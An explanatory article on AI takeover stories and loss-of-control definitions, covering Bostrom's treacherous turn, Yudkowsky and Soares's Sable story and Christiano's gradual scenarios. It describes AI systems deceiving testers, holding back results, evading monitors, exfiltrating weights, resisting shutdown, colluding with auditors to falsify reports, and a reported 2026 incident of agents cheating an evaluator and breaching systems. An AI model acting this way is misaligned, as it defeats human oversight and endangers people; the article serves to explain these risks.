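# AI takeover stories and how they are explained to newcomers

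## What is an AI takeover, and what argument do the stories share?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems whose goals people would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. It has not happened. Computer scientists, philosophers and forecasters have written a good deal about how it could, much of it as takeover stories. These are chronological accounts that start from a world like the present one and end with people no longer in charge. In some, a single system outwits its developer and then everyone else. In others, many systems run companies and public services well for years before problems become apparent.

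The idea of an AI takeover is older than the computer. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, find its first statements in fiction. The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines were evolving and would one day rule their makers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", artificial workers revolt and kill all but one of the humans. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and cited Butler's later novel *Erewhon* as an illustration. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out in a footnote that the machines in that novel never take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised a problem that doesn't involve rebellion, which is how to make sure that the purpose people put into a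 machine is the one they really have. I. J. Good, a statistician, added in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off a rapid chain of self-improvement and escape human control that way. Modern takeover stories draw more on Wiener and Good than on Čapek.

### Takeover and "loss of control"

Official reports use another term, "loss of control", though their definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, applies the term to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. It defines loss of control as one or more such systems operating outside anyone's control, where people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)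 defines it similarly, as systems operating outside human control with no clear path back.

A newer, wider definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The definition includes no condition about how hard it would be to recover.

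The difference matters for the incident the Panel was assessing. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity work between May and July 2026. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This was not loss of control under the February definition, because people stopped it, though it arguably was for a time under the September wording. It was certainly not a takeover, because the agents decided nothing of consequence for the future of anyone outside the two companies.

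The incident is relevant to how far the preconditions for loss of control are already met. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues name three: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the opportunity. In February they judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. By September Bengio, who chairs their report and co-chairs the UN Panel, had listed a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and said that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

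Even on the stricter definition, loss of control differs from takeover, because it concerns what people can no longer do rather than who decides instead. If a program copied itself across the internet and nobody could remove it, but all it did was mine cryptocurrency, that would be loss of control in the February sense but not a takeover. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that most authors use the term to mean losing control of the AI itself, whereas people care about control over things like the food supply. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

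Chin and colleagues also complain that writers often imply the first kind of loss leads to the second without making clear how. Takeover stories are largely attempts to explain this.

### Extinction, misuse and accidents

An AI takeover need not kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes futures after an irreversible loss of control that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity and last indefinitely. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways a takeover could disempower people: AI systems could exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the key role in settling humanity's future. Only some versions of these involve mass death. Extinction without a takeover is just as conceivable, for instance through a virus that a terrorist group designs with AI help. *The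 AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups extinction and permanent disempowerment under "existential risk", a harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. An estimate of existential risk from AI is therefore not an estimate of the chance of takeover or extinction alone.

Misuse differs from an AI takeover in who ends up making the decisions. Grey and Segerie use the word "misuse" for cases where people deliberately deploy AI to do harm, and the system may work exactly as its designers intended. If a junta seizes a country with obedient drones, that is misuse, because the generals rule. Some cases fall in between. Bengio and colleagues say somebody might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good, and the Singapore document adds that loss of control could follow from a deliberate decision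 to release highly agentic systems. Such a case begins with a human choice, but it becomes a takeover if the systems go on to make the decisions themselves and pursue goals that people would reject. Critch and Russell sort harms differently, by whether a unified group created the technology and what it expected or intended. Their approach is more useful for working out whom to hold responsible, though it can place two very similar takeovers under different headings.

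Unlike a takeover, an accident can happen without any system pursuing a goal against anyone. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Bengio and colleagues also discuss reliability failures separately from loss of control, which they say would require systems to use their capabilities to undermine oversight. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes every other kind of risk more likely and more severe, so an accident could still lead to a takeover.

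### The argument in four steps

Most of the stories illustrate one argument. The version below is slightly simplified from Hadshar (2023), *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*.

1. People build AI systems capable enough to take control. These systems do many important tasks at or above human level, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and have information about their own situation, including whether they are in training or in use.
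2. Some of these systems have goals that people would reject.
3. Some of the systems with such goals seek power in order to achieve them.
4. People lose control for good.

Hadshar's last step also includes the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is a value judgement, and someone could accept all the predictions and still dispute it, for example by arguing that people might live well under machines that ran the world.

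Because the second and third steps refer only to "some" AI systems, the argument requires just a few powerful ones to turn out badly. A long record of well-behaved systems is therefore weaker reassurance than it looks. The fourth step addresses whether those systems could hold a bad one in check. But the argument needs every step to be true, so doubts about each one add up. A reader who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance.

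Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, so they reject the first step. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, so they can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth.

The evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. In 2023 Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly chosen objectives, some of it from systems in real use. One American screening program used patients' predicted health-care costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money is spent on the care of Black patients, the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. For the third step, Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power, and the case rested on conceptual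 arguments and formal proofs. Hadshar interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, and several said that examples played only a small part in their concern. One put the weight at 60 per cent theory and 40 per cent examples, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

That picture has since changed. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Such instructions strongly encourage this behaviour. The 2026 incident is better evidence because the agents broke into working systems without a person directing the steps. The Panel concludes that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Even so, people were able to halt the breach of company systems, and it fell far short of permanent control over the future.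 There is still no direct evidence for the fourth step, but direct evidence of an irreversible loss would come too late to prevent it.

One family of stories leaves out the third step. In gradual disempowerment, people hand one function after another to AI systems and lose their influence without any system seeking power. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control and the other kind "active".

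### The basic terms

The second step is about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Misalignment can arise in two places.

*Outer misalignment* means that the objective used in training rewards something other than what people want. In a small-scale example of Wiener's problem, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to get the highest score by going in circles, crashing repeatedly and catching fire, and it never finished the race. Hadshar also cites an experiment in which, under a badly specified objective, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes quite suddenly. If that holds generally, tests on current systems will understate how serious the problem will be in more capable ones.

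*Inner misalignment* means that the system ends up with a goal different from the objective it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct, but the researchers could not have detected the fault from the agent's training scores, because going to that spot had earned the same score as getting the coin. A better scoring rule might have fixed the boat race, but here the researchers needed more varied training or a way to find out what the agent had learned.

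*Instrumental convergence*, which supports the third step, is the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. A system that searches for mathematical proofs and one that sells shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither can continue if somebody switches it off. They don't need malice or a love of power to have these reasons. The claim assumes a system that plans towards a goal over time, and it applies much less to one that answers a question and stops.

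*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff is fast if a laboratory's system goes from matching the lab's best researcher in January to outperforming all the world's researchers combined by March, and slow if that takes fifteen years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually do so because of Good's chain of self-improvement.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. If AI made one developer's research a hundred times faster while everyone else stayed at today's pace, that developer would have a century's lead after a year, roughly the lead of a modern air force over the biplanes of the 1920s. If rivals sped up equally, a year's lead would be worth far less.

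### Story, argument and framing

A story, an argument and a framing can all express the same claim, and readers often confuse them. A framing is a comparison or choice of emphasis that makes an argument or story easier to understand. Critch and Russell use all three to claim that an economy of automated companies could stop serving people and become too entrenched to shut down.

Their story begins with software that helps managers make decisions. The software turns out to be able to do the managers' jobs, and automated companies undercut the others. Soon a group of these companies trade mostly among themselves and need nothing from outside. Living standards rise, and by the time people realize that the companies are using up land, water and air, they depend on the companies too heavily to switch them off. The general argument is that AI spreads while it is useful, and competition pushes companies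 to hand over control and to prefer dealing with others that have done so. People cannot agree on when to slow this down, and once the companies need only one another, they have no commercial incentive to protect human well-being.

Critch and Russell compare the AI industry to a colony that at first depends on its home nation and later grows strong enough to revolt. They also compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. The first comparison illustrates the industry's independence from people and the second people's dependence on the industry, so each covers half of the claim. Neither is evidence for it. Colonists were people who had their own interests before they rebelled, and whether AI systems would have anything comparable is a large part of the dispute.

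Framings, arguments and stories are tested in different ways. Readers can test a framing by asking whether the comparison holds in the respect that matters, and an argument by looking for a false premise. A story needs more care, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Critch and Russell say that their story is just one way events could go. A reader who finds its management software far-fetched has found a fault in the story, but to refute the argument behind it, they would still have to show that competition does not reward companies for handing over control.

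## How does the story of one superintelligent AI go?

In the oldest modern takeover story, an AI system becomes far more intelligent than people and takes control of the world by itself. The story grew out of I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

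In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge includes this condition when quoting him in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good also thought that somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. The takeover story is about what happens if somebody builds the machine and it doesn't meet Good's condition.

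### How fast could a machine improve itself?

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but each round of improvement might be harder than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist most closely associated with the story, set out the possibilities in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement a system gets from putting one unit of improvement back into itself.

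With *k* below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that 1,000 units of thinking improve an AI by the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its effort and tries again, the total gain rises to only about 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth, perhaps until the world economy doubles every few months, but no single system matters much compared with billions of people and all the other machines. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

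An explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and quick returns. The system would rewrite its own software or acquire many more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a factory. Yudkowsky's evidence is that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each large gain in ability. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains, the way an AI could upgrade its own hardware. But evolution works very differently from engineering, and Yudkowsky admits that his summary of evolution is oversimplified.

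The nuclear example also shows how much a small difference could matter. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because a few of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. The physicist Enrico Fermi understood this in advance and raised the reaction in small steps. Yudkowsky says he is not using the reactor to argue by analogy, but he points out that nobody understands machine intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium.

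The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the story widely known in *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives a formula for how fast a system's intelligence grows. Katja Grace explains the formula in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of a chapter-by-chapter guide to the book. The growth rate equals "optimisation power", the effort going into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. At a point Bostrom calls "crossover", the system begins to supply most of the effort itself, and from then on effort rises with intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the two increases cancel out.

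Bostrom thinks the move from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he does not rule out decades or centuries. He calls this takeoff "fast" only if it takes minutes to days, so one lasting three months would be "moderate".

Grace doubts the argument, mainly because it requires either that outside effort is already producing explosive growth before crossover, or that crossover is close. A company reaches crossover only when its own products do most of its work. To show how far away that can be, she imagines that Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement.

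### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom divides the takeover into four phases, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 8* (2014):

1. Before self-improvement takes over, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help to improve itself but still depends on their work.
2. In recursive self-improvement, the seed AI becomes the main source of its own progress. An intelligence explosion follows, and the system acquires important skills that it lacked.
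3. In hidden preparation, the system makes a long-term plan, pretends to be well disposed towards people and escapes their control if it needs to.
4. In open action, it carries out the plan, and may begin by killing people so that they cannot resist.

Bostrom lists six skills that would be especially useful to an AI: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls a skill a "superpower" only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The system doesn't need to start with all six, because one that is very good at AI research could use that skill to acquire the others. The story therefore depends mostly on the second phase, when the system would acquire them. It is hard to see who could stop a system that had all six superpowers.

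The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, questions whether that much intelligence would bring that much power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before it and had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to people what a person is to a mouse, but it might instead be like an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse and does not rule mice.

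### The treacherous turn

The third phase works only if people don't notice it. Bostrom calls the danger a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals once it is strong enough.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, describes how sensible people could come to trust a dangerous AI. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some fatal accidents. Engineers make the machines more intelligent and the accidents become rarer, so the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Meanwhile, researchers test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more capable, and after some final adjustments they let it out. The researchers read their results correctly, but they ran all the tests while cooperating was the system's best option.

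*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, explains why that could change. A weak system has two reasons not to fight people. It gets more by trading and cooperating with them, and its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason applies to a system that can take what it wants and resist its operators.

The turn need not begin with a secret plan. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. For a long time it can only do this by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal hasn't changed and it has deceived nobody so far, though it might now hide the idea until the sponsor can't refuse. In another example, an AI expects its makers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might deliberately malfunction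 in a way that reassures them and let them shut it down, so that they trust its successor too much.

This makes good behaviour weak evidence of good goals, because a friendly system and a patient hostile one would pass the same tests. It also makes the idea hard to refute by observation alone. But people can check Bostrom's claim that the strike comes "without warning or provocation". The agents that broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in 2026 cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it while people could still stop them. That supports the premise that AI systems may conceal what they are doing. It also counts against the assumption that they will all wait until they can win, although a system that did wait successfully would not show up in the evidence.

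### Does it matter which goal the system has?

The story has an outer-misaligned and an inner-misaligned version. In the outer-misaligned version, the system maximises something like production, exactly as its developers trained it to, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. In the inner-misaligned version, the system may have learned to value influence because influence kept helping it score well, or it may have an arbitrary goal and score well only to keep itself running.

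Yudkowsky worries more about the second version, but the events would probably be much the same in both. Either system would have reason to seek power, and either could gain a decisive strategic advantage. By the time people found out whether it wanted factories or something they could not describe, they would already have lost. Early on, though, people might be able to bargain with a system that wants to maximise production, or threaten what it wants, because they can understand its goal. The difference between the two systems also matters a good deal for preventing a takeover, because a better training objective would not be enough to fix the inner-misaligned one.

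### Sable, a version for trained systems

Bostrom wrote before large language models, when it was natural to imagine a seed AI editing its own program. Developers now train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training uses a procedure called gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers, the model's "weights", to make successful outputs more likely. Nobody can read most of what the weights represent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rewrote the story to fit such systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

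SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts the story of Sable, a model trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable has long-term memory, thinks better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable puts some of its effort into the mathematics and the rest into learning and improving how it thinks. Its thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms, built to detect dangerous reasoning in its old form, no longer go off.

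Sable works out that it could do more without Galvanic's restrictions. It knows Galvanic will train it further on the night's results, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and the training strengthens those thoughts in every later copy. It solves some of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to avoid attention. Galvanic is pleased with the results and releases Sable to business customers.

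The copies begin to coordinate. They get Sable's weights out of the company, and one copy runs on computers that nobody monitors. Sable has an alignment problem of its own. It does not understand itself well enough to build a smarter version with the same goals, so it puts off improving itself. Galvanic is about to release a smaller model to the public, and Sable secretly replaces it with one of its own design, which brings Sable into contact with a vast number of people. Over the following months, Sable gathers money and human helpers and sabotages rival AI projects.

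It then causes a pandemic, which the authorities blame on a researcher. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months. People use every available chip to run Sable's smaller model, because it can find treatments, and they bring in robots to replace the workers who have died. Sable can now choose whom to save, and it still needs people to keep the power stations and data centres going. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, it finally understands itself fully and improves itself into a superintelligence. It builds technology that no longer needs people, and it kills them either deliberately or as a side effect of using up the planet.

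Recursive self-improvement is the second phase in Bostrom's account, but in the Sable story it comes almost at the end, after people have lost most of their power. The takeover starts without an intelligence explosion, which later makes the outcome final. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow version that readers could follow. They think Galvanic could just as plausibly have told Sable to improve itself, in which case the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence.

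Sable's goals come from its training, not from a bad instruction that someone at Galvanic typed in. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that training on difficult problems leaves Sable with habits, such as testing the limits of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource. These habits make Sable good at its work, but outside the training tasks they develop into preferences that no one chose. The same training process is why Galvanic cannot read Sable's intentions and why Sable cannot safely redesign itself.

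Some of Sable's abilities go beyond those of the models that existed when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Its single night of thinking would take a person about fourteen thousand years. AI in Context retold the story in a video and listed what it changed from the book to make Sable more like existing systems. In the video, Sable reasons in language, runs as many separate copies and retrains its own weights. AI in Context concludes that a risky situation might not require a major technical breakthrough. But people would have a better chance of noticing this version of Sable's plan, because it reasons in words they can read.

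### What the authors want the story to do

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Sable story as an illustration that ties together the general arguments in the first part of their book, and they say their case rests on those arguments. They predict the story's ending but not the events that lead to it. They set it in the near future because that was easier to write. A realistic future would be full of odd details that readers would find unbelievable, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

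Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique from an AI start-up, criticizes the book for relying on vague theory, parables and the Sable story where readers would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that the story proves nothing by itself. But they also claim that nearly all routes lead to disaster, which one story cannot show. They acknowledge that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but say they had no room for them. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and expect it to make the AI either too easy to align or too weak. The exercise is useful, but failing at it would not show that disaster is likely.

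They also acknowledge a weakness in the plot. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they write that Galvanic could have connected fewer chips or stopped when it saw warning signs, but they think real companies would be even more careless. Still, the outcome depends on a human decision as well as on Sable's abilities, and they place the point of no return at the moment Galvanic continues despite the warnings. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that a later start would help only if people used the extra time to change course.

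### Would one system get so far ahead?

Many people who take AI risk seriously doubt that any single system would get so far ahead of its rivals. Hanson objects that a single project would have to match the capacity of the whole world within a short time, when useful improvements normally come from many places. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose view Grace also reports, argues that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold research up. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about a third faster.

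A related objection is that the superintelligence may not arrive in today's world. If AI systems of roughly human ability exist for several years before anything far superior, researchers will have had time to study them and to use them for safety work and for monitoring their successors. There may also be fewer easy gains left. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet or by running on more hardware. A participant in the discussion below Grace's guide replied that developers would probably have used up such gains on the way to human level. The reply has held up well for reading the internet, since developers trained language models on much of the web long before the models could rival experts.

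Yudkowsky and Soares explain their choice of a single AI in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* They think there is probably a threshold, like the one separating humans from chimpanzees, beyond which a system can develop its own technology. A small difference in ability could then have enormous effects, and one system would cross first. They point out that ChatGPT was almost alone in its class when OpenAI released it. But competitors caught up, and OpenAI's lead did not let it overpower them. AI companies hire each other's staff and learn from each other's products, whereas chimpanzees could not copy what made human brains work.

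Their other answer is that the argument does not need a leap, because several AIs could carry out the same plan together. They add that even with years of warning, safety methods tested on systems too weak to take over must still work on the first ones that could. But engineers often apply lessons from safe tests to dangerous conditions, so this answer needs a reason to expect failure with AI. The treacherous turn is one such reason, because a system that hides its goals makes the tests misleading. The case for expecting failure is much weaker when systems are not working against their testers.

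In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch alternatives to their story, including a gradual one. In this version there is no breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy, and people patch each problem as it appears. Things go mostly well until, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

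## How could many AI systems take control after years of useful work?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the gradual route as a variation on their story, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is more likely than the sudden one. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) says the stereotypical AI catastrophe involves a machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, and he describes two other ways events could go. In both, companies, police forces and governments give work to AI systems because the systems are good at it, and people lose control only after coming to depend on the systems. Christiano says a fast enough takeoff would bring events closer to the stereotype, since AI would have less time to spread. He also expects, on balance, that people will solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe, and his two stories describe what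 happens if they don't.

### Systems that pursue what people can measure

Christiano's first story is based on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it helps people most with goals they can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. Testing is much less useful to a friend who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can score the result. Similarly, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and an investor can see wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources.

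At first, improving the measure also advances the goal. A police AI that has to reduce reported crime may start by preventing burglaries. Once it is more capable, it may get better numbers by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Automated companies first raise their profits by serving customers well, and later by manipulating them and capturing regulators. The shareholders get richer, but they rely on AI advisers that mislead them about what their money achieves.

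People notice some of this and respond with better measures and new restrictions. That works until the economy becomes too complicated for humans to reason about. Then they have to hand the repairs to AI systems as well, and they train those on something measurable too. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while, and partly because the process looks like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and it is outer misalignment on the scale of a whole society.

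Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, doubts that the world would stay in this state for long. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI systems would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agrees. He expects a takeover by force to follow, perhaps within about a year, but thinks the quiet period is the last chance anyone would have to prevent it.

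### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's second story is about inner misalignment. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well too, because good performance would lead people to give it more responsibility.

Christiano is unsure how often influence-seeking systems would appear. Instrumental convergence suggests that they could be common, since the goal their designers intended is only one of many that a system could learn. But training changes systems gradually, so they might learn roughly the right goal before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

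Influence-seeking would also be hard to remove. If people promote the systems that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can catch an influence-seeker only if they can outthink it, so once AI is more sophisticated than people, the inspectors have to be AI systems too. Those systems come from the same kind of training, so the doubt raised by Bostrom's treacherous turn applies to them as well.

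For years, the AI systems make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company steals its investors' money or a policing system seizes resources and resists attempts to shut it down. Eventually, society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. At that point, a system that used to gain influence by cooperating may gain more by coming out of a breakdown in a strong position.

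A takeover is most likely to happen during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop behaving as intended. The disruption puts other systems in situations their training did not cover, so they fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they probably cannot get rid of the influence-seeking systems. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", though he also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

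Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questions why the systems would act together. He argues that those with the most influence have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they would have reason to police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make such an event likely. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, replies that this kind of failure needs little coordination, citing the Chinese commanders who became warlords when central authority collapsed. Systems might also expect people to take their power back unless they moved first.

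Ngo thinks the risk of catastrophe depends a good deal on how much power each AI system has. If each has about as much as a company has today, a group of them would struggle to cause a catastrophe against opposition from the rest, but with about as much as a country has, they could do it fairly easily. He thinks they would probably become that powerful at some point if nobody solved alignment, so he mainly disagrees about whether things would go wrong in this particular way.

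The number of systems also matters for oversight. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees with a listener that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each. But he considers having many systems to be one of many factors that each make the situation a little worse, and says some risk would remain if almost any one of these factors were removed.

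### A factory, an auditor and a false report

In a later story by Christiano, the systems try to make the world look good to the people who oversee them, because their training rewarded this. They have no secret wish for influence. In one early accident, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. People could fix this fault and still end up with a worse one.

Say the factory takes in $100 million in a quarter. The AI that runs it earns a higher score for higher audited revenue, and the AI that audits it earns a higher score when its client is satisfied. They report $130 million. A few months later the owners notice that the extra $30 million never reached the bank.

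The owners start using the corrected figure to score both systems and deduct 300 points whenever a report turns out to be false. If each false million is worth a point, the lie adds 30 points if it goes uncorrected and loses 300 if someone corrects it. Lying now raises the expected score only if the chance of correction is below 1 in 11. The owners also connect the bank records, put cameras in the auditor's office and bring in a second auditing AI. The chance of correction rises far above 1 in 11, and the reports become accurate.

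But the systems may have learned to avoid corrections rather than to tell the truth. Nobody can see the difference as long as every lie is discovered. Several years later, the factory makes parts for other automated factories, using designs that no engineer understands, and sells them to companies that AI systems run. These companies can sell the same parts to one another in a circle and record a sale each time. If people have only a 1 in 20 chance of spotting this, false reports benefit the systems again. The owners could make the penalty ten times larger, but the systems would still benefit from fraud whenever the chance of correction was below about 1 in 100. The safest course for the systems is to control the records, the cameras and the people who might issue a correction, because the chance of correction is then zero, whatever the penalty.

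Christiano's story ends similarly. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the incoming data with reports that are always good, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. None of the machines is a villain, and people's earlier repairs each made sense at the time.

One reader asked why some AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that people would certainly train systems to do this, but that it helps only if people can understand the evidence, which they no longer can in the story. Some auditing systems always report that all is well, while more suspicious ones always report a danger they cannot demonstrate. He considers this one of the more pessimistic parts of the story, because he thinks people would probably have time to use AI to make progress on alignment before events became so hard to understand. But he also made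 the story's society more competent than he expects the real one to be.

### How much of the world the objective covers

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who have compared the main takeover stories, use the idea of a "sensory window" to explain why these outcomes differ. The window is all the information about the world that a system's training takes into account, such as human feedback, unemployment figures and approval ratings. Training favours systems that make this information look good, and gives them no reason to protect anything it leaves out. In the factory, the window was at first one audited number, and the owners later added bank records and cameras.

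The more of the world an AI system's objective covers, the later the point of no return comes, because the system has to be extremely capable to do serious harm undetected. People are also more likely to survive. In Christiano's first story, the objective covers so much that Clarke and Martin put the chance of AI systems leaving some people alone at perhaps 50 per cent, though those people would have little power. In the story of the faked reports, the systems can fool their sensors more easily, so survival is much less likely. In Critch and Russell's story of automated companies, the objective covers only economic output, and extinction is the only likely result because keeping people alive uses up resources. The influence-seekers in Christiano's second story don't have to keep up appearances once they can stop people from taking back control, so they could act earlier than systems that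 must keep making the world look good.

A drawback of a wide window is that it produces fewer warning shots, because it prevents most of the small accidents that would show something is wrong. A narrow window leaves more kinds of accident unpunished, so more of them happen while the systems are still weak. Christiano similarly says that people who deal well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

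Warning shots also require systems that can cheat but cannot foresee the consequences. If the factory and its auditor had planned far enough ahead from the start, they would have expected the bank records to expose them. They would have reported the true figure and waited, and the owners would have had no warning.

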